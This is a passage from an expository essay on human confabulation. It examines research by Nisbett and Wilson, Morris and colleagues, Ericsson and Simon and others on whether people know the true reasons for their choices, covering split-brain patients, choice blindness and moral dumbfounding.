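An accurate report might still be a good guess. A person who remembers repeatedly choosing the larger home can conclude that size mattered to her, just as anyone watching could. Morris and colleagues therefore paired each observer with a chooser. The observer saw the same pairs of options, waited the same seven seconds, learned what the chooser had picked and pressed the same button. After 100 choices, the observer described the chooser's weights and method.

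This was a harder test for the choosers than Nisbett and Wilson's, whose observers answered only general questions. The researchers also paid observers, but not choosers, a bonus for accurate answers. Even so, the choosers' average correlation was higher, at 0.80 for homes and 0.57 for films, compared with about 0.63 and 0.32 for the observers. Choosers were also 24% to 35% more likely to name the correct method, although the statistical evidence for that difference is weaker.

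So the choosers knew something beyond what the record of their choices and shared common sense supplied, but it is less clear that they learned it by introspection. A man who grew up in a cramped flat may already know that he hates small homes, so he could report giving size a heavy weight without having observed anything about the 100 choices he just made. Morris and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. They also found that observers who resembled the chooser demographically did no better than other observers, although they might have been expected to if people were relying on theories typical of their background. But this is a crude check, because two women of the same age and race can feel very differently about traffic.

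A person could also imagine making a few of the choices again and notice which way she leans. This would give her an advantage over any observer and tell her something true about her preferences, but she would be repeating the process rather than reporting how she made the original choices. Morris and colleagues suggest a better test, in which the experimenter uses a subtle visual cue to shift how people choose. If people could report a change that nobody would have predicted, general self-knowledge wouldn't explain their success.

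Observers who were strangers but paid attention did fairly well on choices of homes, so an outsider can work out a good part of what people can say about such choices.

The task also made the true causes unusually easy to notice. Every attribute had a label in the table, and the researchers told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, though not that they would have to report on it. Outside a laboratory, people rarely choose from such tables, and an attribute's effect may be harder to notice when nobody has labelled it. The causes of choices about people may be even harder to notice. The director who rejected Arya, for instance, would have a motive not to notice that sex had affected the decision.

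These studies also could not have detected an effect of position like the one that misled the shoppers in the stocking study. The researchers shuffled the order of the options and fitted weights only for the nine listed attributes. They also excluded anyone who picked the option on the same side more than 80% of the time. This is a sensible way to remove people who were just clicking, but it would also remove people whose choices really did depend on position. The high correlations are therefore compatible with Nisbett and Wilson's findings.

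### Thinking aloud and explaining afterwards

The choosers explained their choices only after making all 100. Researchers can instead have people speak while they are deciding. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that the two kinds of report draw on different information, and that psychologists had been wrong to dismiss both as "introspection".

Their theory starts from short-term memory, which holds the few things a person is attending to. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in her head will at some point hold 315, the product of 7 and 45, in short-term memory, and she can say it aloud. When she adds 3 and 4, she retrieves the answer directly from long-term memory, so she can report the 7 but not how she retrieved it. Practice has a similar effect, because the steps of a well-rehearsed skill no longer pass through short-term memory, so people can't report them.

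Ericsson and Simon divided verbal reports into three levels. At Level 1, people say aloud words that are already in their heads. At Level 2, they first have to put a thought, such as a mental image, into words, which may slow them down but shouldn't change the course of their thinking. At Level 3, they have to do something extra, such as selecting one kind of thought to report or working out a reason. Giving reasons usually belongs at this level, because people don't normally state a motive to themselves for every step they take.

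The theory predicts that thinking aloud won't change how well people perform a task, but that explaining what they do will. In a 1973 experiment, 40 people thought aloud while learning to tell pairs of letters apart, and 20 worked in silence. The two groups solved about the same number of problems, but those who thought aloud took roughly 50% longer. In a 1962 experiment, people solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another. Those who had to give a reason for each move needed fewer moves and later did much better on a harder version.

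This is useful for teachers, but it complicates the study of reasons. Having to give reasons seems to have made people plan more carefully. Their reasons may well have been accurate, but they described a way of solving the puzzle that people had used partly because the experimenter asked for reasons.

In *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (2011), Mark Fox, Anders Ericsson and Ryan Best tested the prediction by pooling 94 studies with almost 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on how well people did a task compared with working in silence (a correlation of −0.03, indistinguishable from zero). Describing or explaining one's thoughts improved performance, and every kind of report tended to slow people down. However, Ericsson was testing his own theory, and later experimenters have found that speaking can hurt performance on some tasks, including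 problems that depend on sudden insight. Because the analysis measured performance, it could also miss cases where two people reached the same answer in different ways.

There is more direct evidence that people do what they say while thinking aloud. In one experiment, people stated a rule for sorting picture cards and then placed each card. An early version seemed to show that people often broke their own rules, but two other psychologists found that the cards had been ambiguous. In their version, people followed their stated rule on all but 11 of 34,408 occasions. Part of this agreement may come from saying the rule aloud, since someone who has just announced a rule has an obvious reason to stick to it.

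Ericsson and Simon thought that many of Nisbett and Wilson's questions asked for information that memory could not contain. For example, the students who read the Updike scene had to say how they would have reacted to it without a passage they had already read. Often the question also came too late, after the participants' thoughts had left short-term memory. People then have to infer an answer, and Ericsson and Simon weren't surprised that the participants' inferences matched those of observers.

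They also pointed out a neglected detail of Maier's experiment with the cords. The people who didn't mention his hint had described the solution as arriving in a single step, while everyone who described several steps did mention it. This suggests that some people failed to report the hint because of how the solution came to them, rather than because people are generally unable to observe their own thinking.

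The strength of a self-report as evidence also depends on what prompted it. If a person solving a puzzle says, unprompted, "I'm trying to free the blue piece first," that is good evidence that she is. It is weaker evidence if she says so only when an experimenter asks whether she had any intermediate goals, and weaker still if she just says yes to "Did you try to free the blue piece first?", because she could say yes without remembering anything.

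Morris and colleagues asked people for a general account of 100 choices. Ericsson and Simon warned that people may answer such questions by generalizing from the few occasions they remember, or by saying how one ought to do the task. But they also allowed that someone who follows the same procedure throughout may simply remember the procedure. For example, a person who decided at the start that she wanted a big home could report this without remembering each pair. That could explain why the reports of weights were so accurate.

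Thinking aloud probably wouldn't have revealed the effect of position in the stocking study, because the shoppers don't seem to have thought about it. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who held that a record of someone's spoken thoughts can be trusted for what it contains but not for what it leaves out.

### Can people learn to introspect?

If people miss some causes of their choices because they aren't paying attention to them, perhaps they could learn to notice them. Adam Morris, who led the research on homes and films, proposes this in a separate paper, *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* (2025). He compares the mind to a well-known experiment in which people busy with another task fail to see someone in a gorilla suit walk through the scene, though anyone who looks for the gorilla sees it. He suggests that we could likewise become aware of many of the mental events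 behind our judgments if we paid attention to them.

Wilson and Dunn (2004), in *Self-Knowledge*, take the rival view that a large part of the mind is inaccessible however hard people introspect, because of how the mind is built. They recommend that people observe their own behaviour and consider how others see them. They admit that both methods have obstacles, and for choices of homes and films, people who had only behaviour to go on did worse than the choosers. Morris agrees that some processes are inaccessible, such as the computations behind our perception of depth, but is more hopeful about the larger steps in a judgment. For example, someone estimating how common murder is might notice that she is relying on how easily examples come to mind.

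Therapists and meditation teachers have long assumed that people can learn to be aware of why they make their choices, and their clients often say they have. A client's own report can't show whether she has gained this awareness or learned a new theory about herself instead.

Some experiments offer more objective evidence about self-knowledge. Adam Hahn and colleagues asked people to attend to their implicit attitudes, the automatic reactions to social groups that researchers measure with timed sorting tasks. People could then predict their own results fairly accurately, although many psychologists had thought these attitudes were unconscious. In another experiment, people judged what they saw, rated their confidence, and received feedback on whether that confidence was justified. They got better at telling when they were right, and the improvement carried over to a memory task. *Domain specific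 enhancement of metacognitive ability following meditation training* (Baird et al., 2014) found that two weeks of meditation training improved people's judgments of their own accuracy in a memory task but not in a perceptual one. A comparison group given a different activity didn't improve in either.

These last two experiments concern whether people know *that* they are right, which is different from knowing *why* they chose an answer. A person might learn to recognize when a memory feels shaky and still not know what produced her answer.

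Studies of guided interviews come closer to showing that people can know why they chose. The interviewer leads someone back through a particular moment and stops her whenever she starts to theorize or justify herself. People interviewed this way are less prone to choice blindness. But going over a choice in detail may also help them remember the face they picked, and a person can notice a swapped photograph without knowing what attracted her to the original. Morris himself calls the evidence for his proposal "suggestive at best".

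To test this properly, he suggests, researchers could train some people to attend to their thoughts, have them make a series of choices like those between homes, and see whether their reported weights move closer to the fitted ones. Observers would get the same training. If the choosers improved more than the observers, better guessing would be an unlikely explanation.

Another test would use the fact that people come to like things they have seen repeatedly, usually without realizing why. The effect disappears when all the showings of an item come one after another. Hardly anyone would guess this, so a trained person who reported that familiarity influenced them when the showings were spread out, but not when they were consecutive, would probably be noticing the difference rather than applying a theory.

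Morris and colleagues told all their participants to attend to how they were choosing, so they can't tell from their results whether doing so helped. A simple first test would be to give that instruction to only half of a new group. But Morris suspects that an instruction won't be enough. The mental events people need to notice are faint and last a fraction of a second, and people have to watch for them while still making the choice. Even with a trained interviewer, people often need more than half an hour to describe a single moment.

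## Why do people give a plausible reason when they do not know the true one?

People who don't know the true cause of a choice seldom say so. Bortolotti thinks this is because they don't realize that they don't know it. A shopper in the stocking study knew which pair she had picked and could remember examining it. Nothing she remembered gave her reason to suspect that she was missing a cause, so it must have seemed easy to explain why she chose that pair.

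### From the question to the answer

The experiments suggest a rough sequence for what happens next, though nobody has observed every stage. The shopper thinks of possible reasons for preferring a pair of stockings, such as softness, colour or knit, and picks the one that best fits common belief, as Nisbett and Wilson proposed. She then gives it as her reason, and it feels to her like a memory.

Bortolotti notes that people who pick a reason because it is generally plausible can overlook the details of the case. A shopper can therefore praise the softness of one of four identical pairs of stockings, and the director who rejected Arya could cite Tim's supposedly greater experience.

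The psychologist Alison Gopnik argued in 2000 that people keep looking for causes because finding an explanation is satisfying in itself, much as sexual pleasure keeps us reproducing. This habit is useful because people who understand causes cope better with the world, but a false explanation can be just as satisfying as a true one. Max Coltheart, who studies delusions, used Gopnik's idea in 2017 to explain confabulation in both patients and healthy people. Hirstein describes a case that fits this idea, in which a hypnotist suggests to someone that they will raise an arm when they hear the word "money". When they hear it, they raise the arm and explain that they felt like stretching.

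Daniel Dennett wrote in 1982 that people in such experiments mistake theorizing for observing. An experiment on eating by Marieke Adriaanse and colleagues shows how this can happen. Participants had to eat 20 grams each of snacks such as carrots and marshmallows while watching a neutral film, and they reported their mood at the time. The next day the researchers told some of them, falsely, that they had eaten far too much. Those in this group who considered themselves emotional eaters recalled being in a worse mood before they ate, which would have helped explain the supposed overeating, but their earlier reports showed no such difference.

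### Split-brain patients

The best-known demonstrations come from patients whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, to treat severe epilepsy. Each half receives what lies on the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand. In most people, only the left half produces speech. If a picture flashes to the left of where such a patient is looking, the information reaches the right half and can guide the left hand, but the patient usually can't say what the picture was.

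In the late 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a teenage patient known as P.S. They flashed a picture of a chicken's claw on the right and a picture of a snowy scene on the left, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. When they asked him why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

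Here the researchers knew what had produced each choice. P.S. was right about why he chose the chicken but wrong about the shovel, which he had chosen because of the snow. He could see that he was pointing to a shovel, he remembered a claw, and he knew what people use shovels for. He built a sensible answer from these and offered it as a fact, not a guess. In another test, the researchers flashed the word "walk" to the right half of a patient's brain. The patient got up and, when asked why, said he was going to get a Coke.

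Gazzaniga concluded that the left half of the brain contains an "interpreter" that continually produces explanations of what a person does and feels. He thinks healthy people have one too.

This conclusion rests on only a handful of patients, all of whom had lived with epilepsy for years before their operations. The evidence also consists mainly of memorable answers, without a count of how often patients gave a false reason and how often they said they didn't know. Some did say they didn't know. In 1967 Gazzaniga described a woman who laughed after he flashed a picture of a nude to the right half of her brain. When he asked what was funny, she first said she didn't know, and then said it was the "funny machine".

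The two halves of the brain are also not always as separate as the classic accounts suggest. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported on two patients who could indicate, aloud or with either hand, whether and where something had appeared anywhere in their visual field, but who still couldn't compare pictures on opposite sides. Other researchers suspect that information had passed between the halves by some remaining route, or that one half had picked up cues from movements controlled by the other.

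P.S.'s explanation of the shovel was still inaccurate, but it supports only limited inferences about other people. Surgery had cut the route by which information about the snow would normally have reached speech, and a healthy shopper has no such cut. His case shows that a person can fill a gap in self-knowledge smoothly and without noticing, but not how often people who haven't had the surgery have such gaps.

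### Three kinds of unavailable cause

The philosopher Ema Sullivan-Bissett distinguishes three ways a better explanation can be unavailable to someone who gives a worse one, and Bortolotti applies them to everyday choices.

Sometimes the person has no way to get the information, which is "strict" unavailability. P.S. is an extreme example. A less extreme one is a shopper who has never heard that position affects people's choices and can't feel it affecting hers.

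In "motivational" unavailability, the person does not want to accept the true cause. Bortolotti imagines the director attending a workshop on equal opportunities, where she learns the idea she was missing, that implicit bias affects hiring. But she thinks of herself as fair, so she accepts that other people are biased and goes on citing Tim's confidence. In a similar case from Sullivan-Bissett, a woman crosses the road when a black man walks towards her, though she would not have crossed if he had been white. Since she considers herself an egalitarian, she is more likely to conclude that he was behaving in a threatening way than that she crossed because of his race.

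The third kind, "explanatory" unavailability, arises when the true cause seems too odd to the person to be a cause. Nisbett and Wilson's interviewer suggested the true cause to shoppers by asking directly about position, but the shoppers dismissed it because it seemed absurd.

Each kind calls for a different remedy. Someone who merely lacks information might change her explanation once she has it. The shoppers needed evidence that position can matter, and the director needs a way to admit bias without giving up her view of herself. Adriaanse and colleagues tried telling people what might have influenced them. They had dieters do a task containing words meant to encourage indulgence and then taste chocolate. Afterwards the dieters tended to rate the word task as mentally exhausting, which gave them an excuse for eating the chocolate. Dieters who had been told that the words might have affected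 their eating did not use this excuse.

Those dieters may have stopped looking for an excuse because the researchers' explanation gave them a better one, since nobody can be blamed for the effect of a hidden cue. The words may also have had no effect on anyone's eating, because the experiment relied on behavioural priming. We therefore can't conclude that the dieters had recognized the true cause.

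### Being right without self-knowledge

People who give a plausible reason will often be right, as Nisbett and Wilson expected. In an invented example, a shopper named Carla makes 100 choices, 70 determined only by quality and 30 only by the item's position. If she always says that she chose by quality, she will be right 70 times without any self-knowledge, and wrong the other 30 times.

Dev makes the same choices but has some sense of what caused them. He correctly cites position in 20 of the 30 cases where it determined his choice, but he also wrongly cites it in 25 of the 70 cases where quality did.

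| | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Right when quality decided (70 choices) | 70 | 45 |
| Right when position decided (30 choices) | 0 | 20 |
| Right overall | 70 | 65 |
| When the speaker cites quality, how often it is true | 70% | 82% |
| When the speaker cites position, how often it is true | never cites it | 44% |

Carla has the better score, but Dev's reports are more useful. A listener who already knows that quality decides 70% of such choices learns nothing when Carla says "quality". When Dev says "quality", the listener can raise the probability that quality decided the choice from 70% to 82%. When he says "position", the listener can raise the probability that position decided it from 30% to 44%.

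The difference is clearer if both move to a stall where the goods are nearly identical and position decides 90 choices out of 100. Carla still says "quality" and is now right only 10 times, because her accuracy depends entirely on how often quality is the cause. If Dev can still tell the two causes apart as well as before, he is right about 66 times.

So when the obvious reason is usually the true one, a high score for accuracy is weak evidence of self-knowledge. This was the case when Nisbett and Bellows's readers judged an applicant's intelligence. To learn whether someone has any access to her reasons, a researcher has to look at cases where the obvious reason is wrong.

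### Reasons that suit a preference

Unlike Carla, people making hiring decisions often have a stake in their answer, and an evaluator who wants a particular candidate can usually find a respectable reason. Suppose a man and a woman apply for a job, and one has a better degree while the other has more experience. There is no fixed rule for which should count more, so an evaluator who prefers the man may decide that whichever qualification he has matters most. Either education or experience sounds like a fair reason on its own, so the pattern appears only when researchers switch the candidates' qualifications and compare the reasons different evaluators give.

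*Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six experiments on hiring and college admissions, with candidates who differed in gender or race. Participants inflated the value of whichever qualifications their preferred candidate had, whether they favoured their own group or another. Norton and colleagues argue that inflating qualifications in this way lets people judge by gender or race while appearing unbiased to themselves and to others.

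Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen reported something similar in *Constructed Criteria* (2005). In one of their experiments, people assessed a man and a woman for the job of police chief. One applicant was streetwise and the other was well educated, and the researchers varied which was which. The evaluators' view of what a police chief needs shifted towards the man's strengths, but they saw the woman as no less streetwise or educated than a man with the same record.

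When evaluators had to commit to criteria before learning the applicants' gender, the discrimination disappeared. This suggests that gender affected which strengths they valued, and that those strengths then affected whom they chose, so the criteria were more than an excuse made up after deciding. An evaluator who said "I picked him because he's streetwise" may have been reporting a true cause but leaving out why she valued street sense.

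A larger replication by Uhlmann and a new group of researchers, published in 2020, found bias in the opposite direction. Male evaluators favoured the woman, and evaluators who considered themselves highly objective tended to choose criteria that suited her. The researchers found some support for two explanations. People who strongly reject sexism may have wanted to favour women, and people familiar with psychology experiments may have guessed the purpose and tried not to look sexist. Criteria can apparently shift in either direction, so it would be wrong to conclude that evaluators generally bend the rules for men. In both sets of results, though, people's stated standards shifted with their preferences.

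### When nobody has asked

People may also look for reasons without being asked, if their own behaviour surprises or embarrasses them. Gabriele Oettingen and colleagues describe such people as acting in an "explanatory vacuum". In a 2006 experiment, they gave people a cooperative task and encouraged some of them, either openly or through hidden cues, to compete. Those who received the hidden cues felt worse than those who were openly encouraged. In a later version, people felt less bad if they had just done a different task that required speed, which gave them an innocent explanation for rushing ahead of their partner.

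Adriaanse and colleagues tested whether this discomfort leads to confabulation. Participants played a video game with either antisocial or neutral content. The experimenter then asked them to help a fellow student with a tedious computer task until they felt they had done enough. Those who had played the antisocial game helped less, felt worse, and rated the laboratory lower on things such as the comfort of its chairs. The researchers interpreted these low ratings as the participants' excuse for stopping early.

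That is a generous reading, because people in a bad mood may dislike the chair more, and a low rating isn't a claim that the chair made them stop. These studies also depend on the kind of priming that later experiments have cast doubt on.

Yoav Bar-Anan, Timothy Wilson and Ran Hassin (2010) had people choose between two games and told them only afterwards whether their game was difficult or easy. People who learned that theirs was difficult said they liked difficult games more than the others did, and used this to explain their choice. The researchers had used pictures of money to steer the choice, but whether or not the pictures worked, the game's difficulty can't have been the reason, because people didn't yet know it. No other team seems to have repeated the experiment.

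### Reasons for other people

In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people produce reasons mainly for others, to justify themselves and to change minds. To do this well, a reason has to satisfy its audience, which it can do without describing how the speaker reached the decision. Someone who expects no objection can therefore stop at the first reason that sounds acceptable.

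If they are right, people should be less critical of their own arguments than of other people's. Mercier tested this with Emmanuel Trouche, Petter Johansson and Lars Hall in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), using a version of the choice blindness trick. Participants solved reasoning problems and gave an argument for each answer. Then they assessed arguments supposedly given by other people for different answers, but one of these arguments was their own. Among those who didn't recognize it, more than half rejected the argument they had given a few minutes earlier. They were more likely to reject it if it was bad.

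This fits the theory well, although the participants were defending answers to logic problems rather than explaining choices. People might also trust their own thoughts more than other people's for reasons unrelated to persuasion.

The audience also affects how people reason before they speak. In a 1989 experiment by Philip Tetlock and colleagues, people thought about issues in a more balanced way when they knew they would have to justify their opinions to someone whose views they didn't know. If they had already stated their opinions, the same demand led them to strengthen their case for what they had said. Someone who asks for reasons only after a decision may therefore get a defence of that decision.

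Unprompted excuses seem to be a problem for Mercier and Sperber's theory, because there is no listener to satisfy. They can answer that people prepare justifications they may need later. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, since any private reason could count as preparation. Morris and colleagues also found that choosers described their own weights better than paid observers did, so what the choosers told a researcher must have contained some information about how they chose. The theory therefore can't treat stated reasons as only for show.

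### When people admit that they have no reason

Occasionally people do say they can't explain themselves. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt gave students a story about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who sleep together once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret, and feel closer afterwards. Most people say this was wrong but struggle to say why. Some mention birth defects or emotional damage, though the story rules out both.

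Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy wrote up the original study in 2000. An interviewer countered each reason the students gave. Many dropped their arguments but kept their verdict, and some said they knew it was wrong but couldn't explain why. Haidt calls this "moral dumbfounding". He thinks that an emotional reaction, in this case disgust, produces the judgment, and that people look for reasons afterwards. The study had only 30 participants and never appeared in a journal, but its finding became one of the most widely cited in moral psychology.

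Critics reply that the students had good reasons. Peter Railton compares Julie and Mark to siblings who play Russian roulette and come to no harm. They still acted wrongly, because they couldn't have known it would end well. In *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015), Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman found that many people don't believe the story's assurance that nobody was harmed. Others think that incest is wrong whatever its consequences. Once the researchers set aside everyone who endorsed one of these reasons, hardly any cases of dumbfounding were left.

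Cillian McHugh and colleagues had earlier reproduced dumbfounding in interviews and on computers. In *Reasons or Rationalizations* (2020), they objected that agreeing with a reason doesn't show that a person based their judgment on it. A participant who ticks "it might harm them" on a researcher's list may only have found it plausible when she read it. They therefore excluded participants only if they had mentioned the reason in their own words as well as endorsing it, and in two of the studies they checked whether people applied the harm principle consistently to other situations. Few did, and some dumbfounding reappeared.

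McHugh and colleagues have the stronger argument here, because their opponents relied on the kind of after-the-fact report whose accuracy is in dispute. But they haven't shown that disgust was the true cause. Bortolotti accepts that someone may reasonably condemn incest because it breaks a rule and have no further reason to give. She responds by citing other experiments, involving bad smells and dirty desks, as evidence that disgust affects moral judgments without people's knowledge. That evidence looks weak after Landy and Goodwin's analysis.

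Students who say "I can't explain it" are also usually admitting that they have no justification, which is different from not knowing what caused their judgment. A student could know that she judges a harmless act to be wrong because she grew up in a religious home, and still be unable to say what is wrong with it.

Even so, the interviews suggest why people so rarely admit ignorance elsewhere. Like the shoppers, Haidt's students offered plausible reasons at first. They gave up only after the story and the interviewer had ruled those reasons out one by one, which nobody did with the shoppers' reasons. An experimenter could do so by handing all four pairs back to a shopper who had praised the softness of hers, asking her to find the soft one with her eyes closed, and then asking her again why she chose it.

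## What harm does a wrong reason do to knowledge?

Bortolotti argues that confabulating a reason for a choice harms people's knowledge in two ways. They make a claim about what caused the choice without adequate evidence, and they often adopt further unsupported beliefs to defend it. The director who preferred Tim to Arya cited his confidence and experience without adequate evidence that they had caused her choice, and to defend that explanation she also had to believe, falsely, that he had more of both than Arya did.

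The further beliefs can outlast the decision. If Arya applies for another job at the company a year later, the director may remember her as the nervous candidate.

### Being wrong about less

A wrong explanation doesn't always do the second harm. Freya was wrong to say that she had chosen her nightgown for its softness, but it really was softer, so her explanation gave her no false beliefs about nightgowns. Bortolotti thinks similar cases are possible in hiring. Suppose Tim had two more years of experience than Arya, but the director would have chosen him anyway because of her bias. If she cites his experience, she is wrong about why she chose him, but what she believes about the candidates' experience is true.

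However, this kind of mistake is harder to find. Bortolotti points out that the further beliefs are easier to expose, because the speaker and the people around her can usually access the evidence. A colleague who compares the two CVs in the original case will see that Tim had no more experience than Arya, and may wonder what did explain the decision. If Tim had had more experience, the colleague would have found nothing wrong.

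The first harm is harder to avoid, because the speaker would need evidence about what caused her choice. Bortolotti considers teaching schoolchildren about hidden influences such as implicit bias, so that the accurate explanation seems less strange to them. She also imagines a shopper in the stocking study who learns about the effect of position and concludes that it must have caused her choice. This shopper has better evidence than before, but her conclusion is too strong. Position may have changed only a minority of the choices, so each shopper can conclude only that it may have affected hers.

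### Do people still know their own minds?

Philosophers have mostly discussed confabulation as a threat to first-person authority, the presumption that people know their own mental states better than anyone else does. Bortolotti describes three versions of this threat. Krista Lawlor argues that what people say about their own attitudes lacks authority because it is less accurate than what others say about them and doesn't match how they later behave. Peter Carruthers argues that people have no special access to their own mental states and have to interpret themselves much as they interpret others. Robin Scaife argues that we should doubt how reliable self-knowledge is, because confabulated explanations are common and almost impossible to tell apart from well-grounded ones.

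Bortolotti replies that a shopper who is wrong about why she chose a pair of stockings still knows which pair she chose, reports the choice sincerely and stands by it. Bortolotti thinks it would be too demanding to require people to know how their attitudes arose as well, since they can't directly experience influences such as implicit bias. She responds similarly to the point about later behaviour: if a shopper praises the texture of one pair and ignores texture in the next survey, this may only show that her taste in stockings hasn't settled.

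Later evidence also weakens the claim that outsiders are more accurate. In the studies of homes and films, choosers described their own weights more accurately than observers who had seen every choice. Carruthers could accept this result, because a chooser who interprets herself has more evidence than an observer, including how she felt while looking at each option.

Choice blindness is harder to reconcile with Bortolotti's reply. Someone who defends a swapped photograph without noticing the swap is wrong about which face she chose, as well as why. But this error may be temporary. When Sagana and colleagues told people that some of their ratings had been false, most returned close to their original opinions.

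The reply also doesn't cover attitudes that are partly defined by their reasons. Suppose Lena wanted a promotion that went to a colleague. She says she is indignant because the panel broke its own rules, but she would have felt just as bad if it had followed them. Lena knows that the promotion upsets her, but indignation is a response to unfairness, and unfairness isn't what upset her. Because she is wrong about the reason, she is also wrong about which emotion she feels, which is probably envy.

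Intentions can work the same way. In Davidson's example, if you are wrong about why you poisoned Charles, you know you meant to kill him but not whether you meant it as a mercy.

Even an ordinary explanation can imply something about the speaker's values. Bortolotti says that the director will come to see herself as someone who values confidence and relevant experience. This might be true if her bias led her to see Tim as more confident and she then chose him for that. But if she would have preferred a hesitant man to a confident woman, she is wrong about what she values in a candidate, which is a failure of self-knowledge even by Bortolotti's standard.

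Her reply therefore works for simple choices, such as which stockings to buy, but less well for emotions, motives and values, which people often care more about understanding.

### Changing one's mind to fit the answer

People may also change their preferences to match a choice they didn't make. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), 40 people chose the more attractive face in each of 15 pairs. They explained six of these choices, but in three of the six the experimenter had secretly swapped the photographs. They then rated the face they had just defended and then the other face. Afterwards they chose from all the pairs again, without swaps or explanations, and finally rated every face on its own.

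People again picked the face they had originally chosen 93% of the time when there had been no swap, but only 57% of the time after a swap. When they hadn't noticed the swap, the figure fell to 44%, so most now chose the face they had originally rejected. In the final ratings out of ten, people scored their original choice 1.2 points above the other face when there had been no swap, but only 0.2 points above after a swap.

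The 44% figure may exaggerate the effect, because people with weak preferences are probably less likely to notice a swap and more likely to change their minds anyway. The drop from 93% to 57% avoids this problem, since it includes the swaps that people noticed. But participants had explained all six of these choices, so the experiment can't show whether giving reasons changed their preferences or whether believing they had chosen the face was enough.

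*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) points out another problem. Participants always rated the supposedly chosen face first, so they may have scored it higher simply because it came first, and this could have influenced what they said later.

Taya and colleagues avoided this in their own experiment, in which 32 people in Singapore chose between 20 pairs of faces on a computer. On ten trials, they only made a choice. On the other ten, they also typed an explanation while looking at a face. In five of these trials, it was the face they had rejected. About six minutes later, they rated all the faces individually in random order, and 25 of them did so again online after an average of 16 days.

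The table shows how much more attractive those 25 people found the face they had originally chosen than the one they had rejected. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely each person's ratings varied.

| | Six minutes later | 16 days later |
|---|---|---|
| Chose without explaining | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Explained the face they chose | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Explained the face they rejected | 0.38 | 0.55 |

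At first, explaining a real choice seemed to strengthen the preference for it, and explaining a swapped one weakened it. Two weeks later, both effects had disappeared. Participants also saw the face again while explaining, so familiarity might have contributed to the early difference, but the time they spent looking at it didn't predict how much their preference changed.

Changes in political opinions have lasted longer. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) asked people at a Swedish university to rate 12 political statements from 0 to 100 on a tablet, including a proposal to return control of elementary schools to the state. The tablet then showed each person four of their answers, two of which it had moved to the opposite side of the scale. Half of the participants only read out each answer and said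 whether it meant they agreed with the statement. The others also explained why they held that view. Everyone rated the same statements again on paper a few minutes later and once more after about a week, and learned only then that some answers had been altered.

The first experiment included 140 people, and the same laboratory repeated it with 232. In both, people accepted about half of the altered answers as their own. When they corrected an answer, their opinion hardly changed. People who accepted an altered answer without having to explain it moved about 20 points towards it within minutes and were still about 10 points from their original position after a week. For those who also gave reasons, the change was about 30 points at first and 20 after a week. At that point, people were still on the opposite side of the issue for 41% of the altered answers they had accepted in the first experiment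 and 47% in the second, compared with 12% and 17% for unaltered answers.

These experiments give good evidence that false feedback changed people's opinions, but weaker evidence that giving reasons added to the change. The researchers randomly chose who had to explain their answers, but they couldn't control who accepted an altered answer. People who had to explain corrected slightly more of the alterations, perhaps because some noticed the problem when they tried to defend the answer. If the people who corrected them had firm opinions, those who still accepted an altered answer would tend to have weaker opinions that were easier to change. When Strandberg and colleagues counted all the altered answers, including the corrected ones, explaining added only about three points in each experiment, which could have been due to chance. Among those who accepted an altered answer, people who talked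 for longer didn't change their opinions more.

Strandberg and colleagues don't consider the participants irrational. We often work out what we think from what we believe we have said before, and the participants had no reason to distrust the tablet. But inferring our views this way makes a wrong reason harder to detect later. If a participant gave the same opinion and reason a week later, an interviewer would probably take this as evidence of a settled view, even though the opinion came from the tablet.

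### Jams and posters

In these experiments, the researchers misled people about what they had chosen. But people can also make mistakes when they look for reasons and nobody has misled them.

Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler published the best-known example in 1991. Students tasted five brands of strawberry jam that experts had ranked for quality. Some students wrote down their reasons for liking or disliking each jam before rating it. These students' ratings hardly agreed with the experts' (an average correlation of 0.11), while the other students' ratings agreed moderately well (0.55).

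In a 1993 study by Wilson and colleagues, students chose a poster to take home. Those who had first thought about why they liked or disliked the posters tended to choose a different type from the other students. Three weeks later, they were less satisfied with their choice than the others were.

Wilson and Dunn think people who analyse their feelings come up with plausible reasons in the way Nisbett and Wilson proposed for the stockings. They don't realize these reasons are incomplete, so they assume their attitude is the one the reasons imply, and this gives them a new attitude, at least for a while. For example, a student may like a painting for reasons she can't put into words, but find it easy to say why a cartoon is funny. If she relies on what she can say, she will choose the cartoon to take home.

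This student's explanation is faithful if she chose the cartoon because it was funny. Looking for a reason still led her to a worse choice, since humour isn't what she wants to look at on her wall every day.

Wilson and Dunn cite other studies in which analysing reasons made people worse at predicting their own behaviour and basketball fans worse at predicting the results of games. In another study, asking people why they liked certain letters of the alphabet removed their usual preference for the letters in their own names.

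The jam study is a poor test of self-knowledge, because a student who disagrees with the experts may still know what she likes. The poster study is better, because it measured the students' own satisfaction. The basketball study also avoids the problem, because the results of games don't depend on anyone's taste. Much of this research comes from Wilson and his colleagues, although others did the studies of basketball and letters.

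Giving reasons sometimes helps people do better. It helped them with the Tower of Hanoi, perhaps because what matters in such a puzzle is easy to put into words, unlike what makes someone enjoy a jam or a painting. If so, giving reasons does the most harm when what matters is hard to describe.

### When other people believe the reason

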